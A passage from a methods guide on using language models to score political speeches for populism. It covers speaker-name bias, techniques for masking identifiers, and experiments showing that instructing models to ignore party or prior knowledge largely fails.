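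The example speeches can also shape what the model expects. Besides Bush, Obama, Cruz, Palin and Morales, the speakers are Tony Blair (0.0), Tony Abbott (0.5), Stephen Harper (1.0), Andrés Manuel López Obrador (1.3) and Robert Mugabe (1.7). Left and right are fairly well mixed across all ten, with the five left-wing speakers averaging 1.06 and the five right-wing speakers 0.76.

The regions are much less balanced. The seven speakers from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia average 0.59, while the three from Mexico, Zimbabwe and Bolivia average 1.67, and none of those three scores below 1.3. A model that recognises the speakers could learn to give Latin American and African leaders higher populism scores. Anonymising the examples or adding a low-scoring speech from one of those regions would help. Jung and colleagues had already added the Abbott, Cruz and López Obrador speeches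 to fill gaps in the scale, so there is precedent for adding another.

The best models agreed closely with the human coders on the twelve test speeches. The last row of the table, calculated from the published human scores, shows how well a coder would do by ignoring the speeches and giving each leader his own average score.

| Coder | Correlation with human scores | Average size of error | Slope |
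|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.97 | 0.15 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.61 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| Each leader's own average | 0.83 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The imaginary coder's correlation of 0.83 is high because the test has only three leaders, and nearly all the populism is in Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's speeches. The speeches by David Cameron and Montenegro's Milo Đukanović all score close to 0, except one by Đukanović that scores 0.5. A correlation above 0.9 is therefore weaker evidence that a model is reading the text than it seems. The top models beat the imaginary coder largely because they correctly rated Erdoğan's international speech as not populist. A better test would include many leaders, each with speeches that vary widely in how populist they are.

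Weak agreement with human coders does not have to come from the speaker's reputation either. Llama 4 Scout gave Erdoğan's campaign speech an average score of 0.20, while the human coders gave it 2.0. A model that relied on his reputation would have scored the speech much higher, so Llama 4 Scout seems to have misread it.

The slope measures how much a model compresses the scale. It comes from a regression that predicts the human scores from the model's scores, and a slope above 1 means that the model's scores are too close together. For GPT-5 at high reasoning, the fitted line is approximately:

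human score = 0.03 + 1.17 × model score

GPT-5 gave an average score of 1.44 to a speech Erdoğan gave at a ribbon-cutting ceremony. The linear correction raises this to 1.71, close to the human score of 1.73. Because the correction was fitted to these same speeches, a researcher should expect a less close match on new ones and would need a larger sample to estimate it. The correction also treats every speaker alike, so it cannot remove the effect of a speaker's name on the model's scores. It makes sense to withhold the names first and then estimate the correction from the blinded scores.

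Human coders may also have known who was speaking. Team Populism's *Step 8*, a page from its coder training, presents completed scoring sheets under the names of Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders, Bush and Marco Rubio. Coders also have to speak the language of the speech and know about politics, so many would recognise a national leader even without a name. If a model agrees slightly less with the human scores once the names are removed, the drop alone cannot show whether the model lost useful context or its scores no longer reflect the coders' expectations.

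### Leaders' reputations as data

In *Do Elections Moderate or Polarize Political Rhetoric?*, Boeri, Nikiforova and Tabellini (2026) deliberately use a language model's prior knowledge to identify populist leaders. They study about 3.4 million tweets by 367 political leaders in 21 countries. They use an existing classification for a few leaders and ask GPT-4o mini about the others, with the question "Is leader X from country Y commonly considered a populist leader?" A person then reads each answer and classifies the leader as populist, non-populist or ambiguous.

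The question is about the speaker's reputation, so the model needs the name to answer it. The question omits the speaker's party, which suits a study of individuals. Boeri and colleagues classify Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as a populist and Mitt Romney as a non-populist, although the party-based measure they use for comparison classifies the Democrats as non-populist and the Republicans as populist.

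Although the question was simple, classifying the leaders required judgement. After the first round, 29 leaders were still ambiguous. Boeri and colleagues counted 16 of them as populist because at least one of three published sources described their party that way. They also put the other 13, including Brazil's Lula da Silva, in the populist group for the main analysis, and checked that the results held when they moved them out. About a third of the 86 leaders in the populist group had therefore been ambiguous after the first round.

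Boeri and colleagues estimate how easily an observer could guess whether a leader is populist from a single two-word phrase in the leader's tweets. They do not use the language model to score the tweets for populism. The estimate is 0.5 if populists and non-populists use the same phrases equally often, and 1 if they never share any. The two groups' language diverges over the two quarters before an election, and at the election the difference is 10% to 15% of a standard deviation above its usual level.

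Using reputation for the labels and tweets for the language avoids the most obvious circularity, but the two are not fully independent. A leader's reputation comes partly from what the leader has said, perhaps especially during campaigns, when journalists pay most attention. The labels might then fit campaign language better than everyday language, which would make leaders easier to classify near elections. Boeri and colleagues' second measure, which compares each leader with the average for the country and uses no populist labels, also rises before elections, by about 5% of a standard deviation. This is evidence that the language really changes, though the change is smaller on this measure.

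Hindsight is another problem, because the tweets run from 2013 to 2022 but the question to GPT-4o mini has no date. An answer may therefore reflect what a leader became later. Boeri and colleagues found at most four leaders who might have switched type and used the most recent classification for each. Specifying a time period in the question would make its meaning clearer, although later events might still influence the model's answer.

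### What to withhold for each purpose

The table applies to the information the model receives when it assigns the score. The researcher can keep other information in a separate file and add it afterwards. Country, date and office are best checked together, because the combination may identify the speaker even when each detail seems harmless.

| | Populism in a speech | Hostility between parties | Intended meaning of an unclear statement | A leader's reputation |
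|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker** | Withhold, including in example speeches | Withhold | Withhold | Keep |
| **Party** | Withhold | Withhold, then add after scoring | Withhold in the first run, include in a second, report both | Leave out if the question is about the person |
| **Opponents** | Keep if the model needs them to recognise the elite under attack | Keep, or use a consistent label for each | Keep | Not needed |
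| **Country** | Withhold for heads of government; otherwise include only if needed | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| **Date** | Withhold | Keep the year to identify office-holders; test a sample without it | Keep the year if the meaning depends on events | State the period |
| **Office** | Withhold | Withhold the speaker's, keep the opponents' | Include only if the meaning depends on it | Not needed |

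## Removing names and other identifiers from the text

A researcher can easily leave the speaker's name out of the prompt, but identifiers in the text are harder to remove because politicians refer to themselves, their parties and their opponents in many ways.

### The masking procedure

Masking starts with the metadata stored alongside the text, such as the file name, heading, account name and web address. The script should send the model none of this unless the task needs it. Parliamentary transcripts need checking too, because they often print the speaker's name before each turn, and the chair may say "Thank you, Ms Keller" at the end. Replies and quoted posts on social media can add a second speaker, who is often identifiable, so Yeste and colleagues left them out of their Spanish study.

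The researcher then searches the text for the speaker's name, party, account names, slogans and offices. A list of known names catches most of these if it includes much more than full names. For three party leaders, Yeste and colleagues listed surnames, words built on a surname ("sanchismo", the politics of Pedro Sánchez), regional party branches and the parties' European groupings. They also picked out 54 party slogans by hand from the 203 hashtags that appeared at least three times. They kept first names that appeared without a surname, because "Pedro" usually meant somebody else.

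Name-detection software can find people who are not on the list. References to offices need human judgement, because "the prime minister" may be the speaker in one speech and the speaker's target in the next. Places and nationalities can also be identifying. When *Poli-Bias* replaced only the names of two countries in conflict, the model GLM-4.7 could still identify both in 45% of cases. Also masking their nationalities, capitals, leaders and characteristic places reduced this to 10%.

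The next step is to choose a replacement and use it everywhere, including in any example speeches in the prompt.

Someone should read a sample of masked texts beside the originals, with the same number from each party. An automatic search for surviving names is a useful first check, but it finds only names that are already on the list. If a reader finds no missed names in 100 texts, as many as 3% of all the masked texts could still contain one.

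Finally, the researcher uses a rule written before any scoring to discard texts that no longer make sense. Yeste and colleagues dropped a post if it had fewer than 40 characters, fewer than seven words besides the placeholders, or more than three placeholders in 80 characters or fewer.

### Four kinds of replacement

The passage below comes from an invented speech by Anna Keller of National Renewal.

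> We in National Renewal warned Martin Lindt that his budget would ruin our farmers. Lindt laughed and called it "another Keller scare". Eva Brandt told him to apologise, and Lindt refused.

**Deletion** takes out the names and puts nothing in their place:

> We in warned that his budget would ruin our farmers. Laughed and called it "another scare". Told him to apologise, and refused.

The passage keeps its tone, so a model could perhaps still score it for populism. But the last sentence now reads as if Keller's own party demanded the apology. Iakovlev's measure of hostility would not work at all, because the model has nobody left to rate. A language model could repair the grammar, but it would also change some of the wording the study is meant to code.

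**One generic placeholder** keeps the sentences whole:

> We in PARTY warned PERSON that his budget would ruin our farmers. PERSON laughed and called it "another PERSON scare". PERSON told him to apologise, and PERSON refused.

PERSON now stands for three people, so the model cannot determine whether the person who laughed is the one who received the warning. It also cannot detect that Keller attacks one politician and sides with another.

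**Numbered placeholders** keep people distinct:

> We in PARTY 1 warned PERSON 1 that his budget would ruin our farmers. PERSON 1 laughed and called it "another PERSON 2 scare". PERSON 3 told him to apologise, and PERSON 1 refused.

The model can now rate PERSON 1 and PERSON 3 separately, and the researcher can look up who they are afterwards. The labels also remove background information about these people. Lindt might be a powerful minister or a local councillor, which matters if the codebook asks about a corrupt elite. The label MINISTER 1 would restore this information, but it could also help the model identify him.

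**Fictional names** produce the most natural text:

> We in the Civic League warned Paul Hauser that his budget would ruin our farmers. Hauser laughed and called it "another Vogt scare". Clara Stein told him to apologise, and Hauser refused.

This version loses the same background about Lindt and adds new associations. "Civic League" sounds moderate, and there may be a real politician called Paul Hauser. Even invented names can affect a model. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) had models rate eight made-up countries. Qwen, a Chinese model, rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest (+0.88) and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest (−1.03), while the French model Mistral rated Bretherland highest.

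### What placeholders cost in accuracy

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, ran five models on eleven general tests, with and without numbered placeholders in place of identifiers. With placeholders, scores typically fell by less than 5 percentage points on several tests, but by 22 to 47 points on a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, which depends heavily on specific names. The more capable models lost the most.

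The researchers also compared ways of replacing identifiers on three of the tests, using GPT-4o mini. Methods that kept people and places distinct did better than a single "redacted" marker. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no clear difference. These results support numbered placeholders as a sensible default, but none of the tests involved scoring political language, so they do not show how much accuracy a study of populism would lose.

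Sage and Greco (2026) found no such advantage in a comparison on political text. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* describes their entry to a competition on detecting evasive answers, where the task was to decide whether American presidents had answered interview questions clearly, ambiguously or not at all. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on labelled answers and tested it on 308 others. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three categories.

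| Masking | Macro-F1 | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.013 |
| One placeholder for every person | 0.570 | 0.006 |
| Numbered placeholders | 0.566 | 0.016 |

Masking lowered the scores by 0.015 to 0.019, which is about as much as they varied between runs. The choice of placeholder made almost no difference. Sage and Greco masked only people's names and used software to find them, so some of the loss may come from detection errors.

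The comparison provides little evidence about masking for populism scores. Detecting evasive answers is a different task, and a model trained on masked examples can adapt to placeholders during training, which a prompted model cannot do. Sage and Greco also measured only overall accuracy, which can hide a change in skew.

Researchers who train their own classifier can also remove texts that name politicians before training. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) found significantly less bias towards well-known politicians in a model trained this way, though other political biases could remain.

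Masking can remove useful information. In a finance study, *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini estimate the risk of a credit downgrade from transcripts of companies' calls with investors. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training. Its estimates still predicted downgrades better when they were based on the original transcripts than on the masked ones.

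Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with layoff announcements, which may be a bad sign from a struggling retailer but a good one from a profitable technology firm, and which become identical after masking. They attribute about 41% of the loss to evidence that disappeared or that the model replaced with a different passage, and the other 59% to the model reading the same passage differently.

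Their software also masked numbers, dates and places. Leaving either the numbers or the names of companies and people unmasked recovered much more of the original score than leaving the places unmasked. A researcher coding speeches should therefore mask only what identifies the speaker. In a populist speech, for example, "Wall Street" and "Brussels" may refer to the corrupt elite, so masking them as place names could remove evidence of populism.

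Information loss also complicates the name-swap test, because a score that changes after masking may reflect lost context instead of a name effect. The model may also be reacting to the placeholder itself. *Poli-Bias* estimated this last effect by masking invented countries too, since they have no reputation to hide. On a scale from 0 to 15, masking lowered scores by 0.25 points for pairs of countries in conflict and by 0.05 for invented pairs:

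effect of hiding real identities = −0.25 − (−0.05) = −0.20

The remaining −0.20 could reflect bias or useful knowledge about the countries. A study of speeches could run the same check with texts about invented politicians.

### Fictional names for 1,319 politicians

The main test of fictional names is *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025), in which models classified sentences as positive, neutral or negative about the politician named. The paper came before the audit of 984 politicians and has the same first author.

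The researchers took 450 sentences from European news, 150 for each label, and put the names of 1,319 real politicians into every one. They rejected sentences that would become false or odd with another name, such as one that described Christine Lagarde as director of the International Monetary Fund. Each sentence had a male and a female version. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen, labelled the sentences in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, producing nearly 25 million labels.

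A model that ignored the name would give a sentence the same label every time. To measure how far each model fell short of this, Elbouanani and colleagues used entropy, which is 0 when all the labels agree and rises as they spread out:

entropy of a sentence = −(sum over labels of p × log₂ p)

inconsistency = average entropy over all sentences

Here p is the share of names that get a particular label. The base of the logarithm, 2 in this example, affects only the unit. Suppose a model labels three sentences under 100 names each:

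| | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Sentence 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |

For sentence 3, the calculation is −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1. The model's inconsistency is the average of the three values, 0.49. The highest possible value with three labels is 1.58.

Entropy does not show which names get the better labels. In sentence 3, it is 1.00 whether the 50 neutral labels all go to left-wing politicians, which would make the model badly skewed, or are spread evenly across parties, which would make it only erratic. Entropy also does not measure accuracy, so a model that answers "neutral" to everything gets a perfect score of 0. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore report accuracy alongside inconsistency, as well as average sentiment for each political group.

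With the real names, every model was inconsistent in every language. On average, the models were more positive about left, centre-left and centre politicians than about right and far-right ones. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages.

The researchers then had GPT-4 invent a name for each politician, matched on gender, birth year and country, and ran the test again. Inconsistency fell significantly, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The paper shows both changes in a chart without giving the numbers. CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary from the French institute where the researchers work, says the method can halve political bias without affecting performance, but does not specify the measure of bias.

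The average sentiment scores for individual names also suggest a large effect. John F. Kennedy (+0.13) and Donald Trump (−0.23) were 0.36 apart, while the highest and lowest fictional names were only 0.09 apart.

Some differences remained. Female names averaged +0.03 and male names −0.01, and the models rated Russian and other non-Western names lower. Three of the ten lowest-scoring fictional names used the first name Vladimir. Another, János Sárközi, tied for last and has nearly the same surname as former French president Nicolas Sarkozy. That may be a coincidence, but the researchers recommend checking that invented names are not politically charged.

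These differences can carry over into party comparisons, because replacement names matched on gender and country preserve each party's mix of both. The effect of gender is likely to be small, as it was in the audit. The researcher can avoid the differences in national origin by drawing all the replacement names from one pool.

Fictional names may not work as well in speeches. The researchers had already removed sentences whose details gave away the person, whereas a real speech mentions many offices and events that contradict an invented name or reveal the true one. Also, as in the audit, the named politician was the person described, not the speaker.

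### Where masking fails

Long texts give the software many chances to miss a name. If it finds 97% of mentions and a speech contains 20, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, assuming the misses are independent. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries, and the best existing tools left at least one complete item of personal data visible in 61% of Russian documents and 58% of British ones. The items included addresses and identity numbers as well as names, so the figures are only a rough guide to speeches.

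*Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a study of search queries, notes that name detectors perform poorly on surnames that are also ordinary words, especially without capital letters. The same problem can occur in informal posts and automatic transcripts.

In many languages a name also changes form with its role in the sentence. Russian surnames have different endings in different grammatical cases, so a search for the basic form will miss some mentions. Fictional replacement names need the right endings too. Beskorovainyi's software, which puts the original names back after a model answers, restored only 94.6% of Russian name placeholders correctly, mainly because it produced wrong forms of surnames.

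Nicknames are even harder to remove. "Merkozy" combines the names of Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy, and "PPSOE" merges Spain's two largest parties into a single target. A search for whole names would find neither, so the person who checks the sample should know the country's politics.

Software also masks too much. *RAT-Bench* (2026) found that many false alarms from name detectors were phrases that looked like names but identified nobody. Language models can do the masking instead, but their results depend on the model and the prompt.

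A placeholder can hint at the author's political side. Yeste and colleagues replaced the names of the three party leaders with POLITICAL_ACTOR but kept the names of other politicians. In posts by the two opposition leaders, Alberto Núñez Feijóo and Santiago Abascal, the placeholder almost always stood for Sánchez. These two wrote 55% of the posts that passed the checks but 86% of those containing the placeholder, so a model could use it to guess which side the author was on. Replacing every politician's name with the same kind of placeholder would weaken this clue.

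Replacing names with numbers or letters can also bias a model's judgements. In *Poli-Bias*, GLM-4.7's judgements about which country a response favoured were partly biased towards one of the two labels, "Country X" and "Country Y". Assigning the labels at random in each text stops such a bias from always helping the same side.

Masking can also affect one party's texts more than another's. The table shows the results for the Spanish posts, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

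| | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 3,295 | 3,032 | 1,298 |
| Discarded | 1.3% | 3.9% | 12.8% |
| Remaining posts with any placeholder | 41% | 52% | 66% |
| Remaining posts with POLITICAL_ACTOR | 5% | 23% | 25% |

Most of the 326 discarded posts were greetings, slogans or captions that were already too short before masking. Only 24 were discarded solely because masking left too little text. A party that communicates in slogans would still lose more of its material. For example, if the 12.8% of Abascal's posts that were discarded would have averaged 1.5 for populism and the rest averaged 1.0, leaving them out would lower his average from 1.06 to 1.00.

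Placeholders were also more common in Abascal's remaining posts (two-thirds) than in Sánchez's (fewer than half), so any loss of accuracy they cause would affect Abascal's posts more. Researchers should publish these counts for each party, and can score the discarded texts in their original form to see whether they differ from the rest.

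## Instructing the model to ignore party and prior knowledge

Masking takes work and can damage the text, whereas an instruction to ignore the speaker's identity adds only one sentence to the prompt. A researcher can combine the instruction with masking as a second safeguard, or leave the names in and rely on the instruction alone. Most of the experiments test the instruction without masking, and their results give little reason to rely on it.

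### What the different instructions require

Researchers use several instructions that sound alike but set the model different tasks.

| Instruction | What the model has to do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the party named | Read the name but score the text as if it were absent | The name is still in the prompt |
| Judge only the text | Set aside everything it learned about the speaker, party and period | It may need some of that knowledge to understand the text |
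| Do not guess the speaker | Avoid working out who wrote a masked text | The researcher cannot see whether it has done so |
| Answer as if you did not know the party | Estimate the score it would have given without the name | It has to predict its own behaviour |
| Answer as an average citizen | Imitate someone who knows less about politics | Such a person may rely on party names more, and the codebook assumes a trained coder |

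Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested the "ignore the party" and "average citizen" instructions on political statements. The evidence on "as if you did not know" comes from other subjects, and "do not guess the speaker" appears to be untested.

### The experiment with human coders

The original experiment tested human coders. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. They removed the party names, then randomly assigned each statement a new one or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for...". The other names were the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) and the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ).

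Ten coders each read all 200 statements and labeled each one's view of immigration and multiculturalism as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear. Because names were assigned to statements at random, a consistent difference between parties had to come from the names.

The coders judged statements more positively when they carried the Greens' name and more negatively when they carried the FPÖ's. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect. The Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more positive code by about 2.6, and the FPÖ's name roughly halved them (calculated from Vallejo Vera and Driggers's reanalysis of the data). The abstract of the original article gives the FPÖ result in the opposite direction, which looks like an error. The coders seemed to use the party names mostly when a statement was ambiguous.

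### The same statements with four models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Because a model can start afresh each time, whereas a person would remember statements they had already coded, each model coded all 200 statements under all five conditions (four party names and no name). The researchers repeated this ten times, which gave 10,000 codes per model, and used the most common code from the ten runs in their main analysis.

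The table shows how each name changed the probability of each code, in percentage points, compared with the same statements without a name. The neutral figure for the FPÖ follows from the other two.

| Party name | Positive | Neutral or unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| SPÖ | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| FPÖ | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

The ÖVP's name made the codes slightly more negative, an effect that was statistically significant only when the analysis allowed for differences between statements.

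A study that left the party names in would find the Greens 29.8 percentage points more likely than the FPÖ to get a positive code, even if the two parties had published identical statements. Some of the codes might still be right about what a Green or FPÖ politician would mean by an ambiguous sentence, but the whole gap is an error if the codes are supposed to measure only the words.

The models relied on party names more than people did. The names of both centrist parties affected the models' coding but not the human coders'. When a statement already seemed negative without a party name, adding the FPÖ's name led every model to code it as negative almost 100% of the time, compared with 80% for people.

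*Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, the 2024 version of the study, reports that the Greens' name has an effect of 45.6 percentage points for models and 22 for people. The figure for models is much higher than the 13.9 in the table because it describes a borderline statement, which the models would have coded neutral about 77% of the time without a name (calculated from the published coefficients). The 13.9 is closer to an average over all the statements, many of which are too clear for a name to matter. The comparison with people is rough because the models and the human coders started from different mixes of codes.

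GPT-4o also agreed with the human coders much less about some parties than others. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.68 for statements under the SPÖ's name and 0.37 for those under the FPÖ's. The coders and the model had seen the same names, so the low figure for the FPÖ means that they reacted to its name differently.

### Telling the models to disregard the party

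Vallejo Vera and Driggers then changed the prompt in three ways. One version told the models not to take the party into account, another told them to answer as an "average citizen", and the last told them to answer as a "citizen with low information".

None of the three removed the effect of the party names, which kept the same direction and a similar size. All three increased the positive shift for the Greens and the SPÖ, so the instruction to ignore the party may have made the skew worse. The article's main text reports the direction of the increase but not its size. For example, if the instruction had added 3 points to the Greens' shift and left the FPÖ's unchanged, the false gap would have grown from 29.8 to 32.8 points.

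The new prompts made no significant difference to statements without a party name. This suggests that the prompts did not make the models' coding more positive in general, and that the extra positive shift depended on the names.

The citizen prompts seem to have failed for a different reason. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that the models portray ordinary and poorly informed people as relying more on party names. Voters who know little about a policy often judge it by the party proposing it, so a model that imitates them well should become more biased. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

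The test also covered only one topic, one country and one version of the "ignore" instruction. The party name was part of the sentence being coded, as in "We Greens", and may be harder to ignore there than in a separate line of the prompt that names the speaker.

### Less divisive topics and higher temperatures

The effect largely disappeared on other topics. Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the same party names to 200 statements, most of them on less divisive issues, drawn at random from a collection of 12,329 from Austrian parliamentary debates and party press releases. The models' codes did not diverge according to which party was named. Naming any party made GPT-3.5's codes more negative and GPT-4o's less negative, but a shift that all parties share does not distort comparisons between them.

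The researchers conclude that a party's name influences a model's coding when the model associates that party with a clear position. Austrian parties have well-known positions on immigration but often no distinctive position on smaller matters. If this is right, populism coding probably resembles the immigration test more than the second test, because many parties have a firm reputation for being populist or not. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with populism scores.

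Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did not fix the problem either. The main tests used 0, the least random setting. At 1 and 1.25, the models gave fewer positive codes overall and were less consistent from run to run. The effects of the party names mostly remained, and statements under the FPÖ's name typically became more likely to get a negative code. But the results varied between models. At a temperature of 1, the effect of the FPÖ's name became more negative for GPT-3.5 and less negative for Llama 3.1.

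### Evidence from newer models

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). Models have become much better at following instructions and reasoning since then, so current ones may not fail in the same way.

The closest test on 2026 models changes the named source of a text but does not tell the models to ignore that source. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) reports a study in which models rated the strength of short political arguments from 0 to 1. The study attributed each of six texts to different sources and collected 2,976 ratings from models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol.

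GPT-6 Sol gave an argument based on national security an average rating of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For an argument based on civil rights, the averages were almost the same, at 0.742 and 0.721. A general preference for one organisation would have produced a similar gap on both arguments, so it does not explain these results. Loi suggests that a rating may depend partly on whether the argument fits the source's expected position, as with DeepSeek and the Chinese supporter of Taiwan's independence. The study did not separate this fit from other differences between the sources, such as credibility.

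Loi also calculates how much the gap between two sources changes from one text to the other. The change exceeded 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but stayed below 0.05 in every comparison for GPT-4o. So the newer models were no less sensitive to the source than GPT-4o, which the party names had clearly affected in the Austrian test. But rating the strength of an argument differs from coding by a written rule, and the study did not test the texts without a source, so it cannot show which source raised or lowered a score.

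In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that models were much less sensitive to labels in a non-political setting. They asked 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. The comments carried different labels, such as "written by human" or "written by AI". People rated comments with faulty reasoning 2.40 on average without a label, but 3.35 when the label credited a human. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels, even though the prompt drew attention to the labels and did not tell the models to ignore them.

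The researchers deliberately chose neutral topics, and "human" and "AI" imply no political position. The result therefore fits the Austrian finding that a name matters most when it creates an expectation about the content, and it does not show that the same models would ignore a party.

Longer texts do not necessarily solve the problem. In a follow-up experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the stated author affected the scores of full-length research proposals, but the actual author made no significant difference.

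### Asking for the answer a model would have given

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) showed that an instruction can succeed in one sense and fail in another. They tested decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They wrote 65 scenarios and varied the person's race and gender to produce 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each scenario that mentioned neither, which showed how the model decided without that information.

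They measured each decision in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A logit of 0 means a 50% chance of "yes", 2 means about 88% and 4 means about 98%. The table gives the average distance between a model's answer and its blinded answer.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
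| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and the one that most directly asked for the blinded answer moved them furthest. The instructions did reduce some of the differences between racial and gender groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all three, and Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger under two.

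These results are compatible because an instruction can push everyone's scores in the same direction while bringing the groups closer together. An invented example with populism scores shows how:

| | Party A | Party B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No names | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Names included | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Names included, with an instruction to ignore them | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The instruction halves the false gap between the parties but makes both look more populist than they do without names. It would help a researcher who only compares parties but hurt one who counts the speeches above a threshold. To see both effects, the researcher has to compare the instructed scores with blinded scores as well as uninstructed ones.

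Christian and Mazor also gave the models a version of the scenario without race and gender, in the same conversation as the original, and told them to consider only that version. Race and gender no longer had a significant effect, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones (3.81 logits for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1). A model that masks a speech should therefore score the masked version in a new conversation, where it can't see the original.

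When the models were given the answer that a separate copy had produced from the blinded scenario, both usually adopted it, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. Text coding does not need this step, since the researcher can use the blinded copy's score directly.

Instructions can also overcorrect. In another test, the models had to choose sides in a dispute between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side by an average of 9.34 logits, but when instructed not to be biased towards the user, it favoured the other side by 5.94. A prompt that warns a model against treating right-wing speakers too harshly could similarly make it treat them too leniently.

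General instructions to be fair may have very little effect. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had models choose between different countries' views of historical events, then added a line asking for unbiased answers free of stereotypes. For GPT-4o mini and the Russian model GigaChat-Max, the results changed by less than 2%.

### Asking a model to forget the past

The largest test of instructing a model to ignore prior knowledge comes from research on forecasting. Researchers would like to measure how well a model predicts events by asking it about past ones, but it may have learned the answers in training. One proposed solution is to tell it to use only what was known before a certain date.

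Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 questions from forecasting competitions. They told the models to use no information from after 1 January 2023. Some questions had been settled before any model's training cutoff, and others only after every model's cutoff. If the models had obeyed, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

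Li and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets. The remaining gap could have arisen because the later questions were harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known, which suggests that DeepSeek-V3.2's better score came from leaked knowledge.

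The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are more strongly encoded in a model. By the same reasoning, a famous leader's reputation should be harder for a model to ignore than that of an obscure member of parliament, although a forecasting test cannot confirm this.

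Reasoning did not fix the problem. The three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) had a larger average gap than the other six, at 0.086 against 0.064. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of their written reasoning did not refer to anything after the cutoff date, but their gap was still larger, at 0.097 against 0.067. So if a model's justification for a populism score does not mention the speaker, a researcher cannot conclude that the speaker's reputation had no effect.

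*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports more favourable results, at least for simple facts. Its researchers gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B an artificial cutoff date and checked whether their answers fit it. The models succeeded in about 82.5% of cases when the question asked directly about a fact that had changed, such as who was president, but in only 19.2% when later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as of 2018 should say the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them.

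Coding a speech is closer to the indirect case. A speaker's reputation as a populist may affect how the model reads an ambiguous passage, even though a researcher coding for populism does not ask the model about that reputation.

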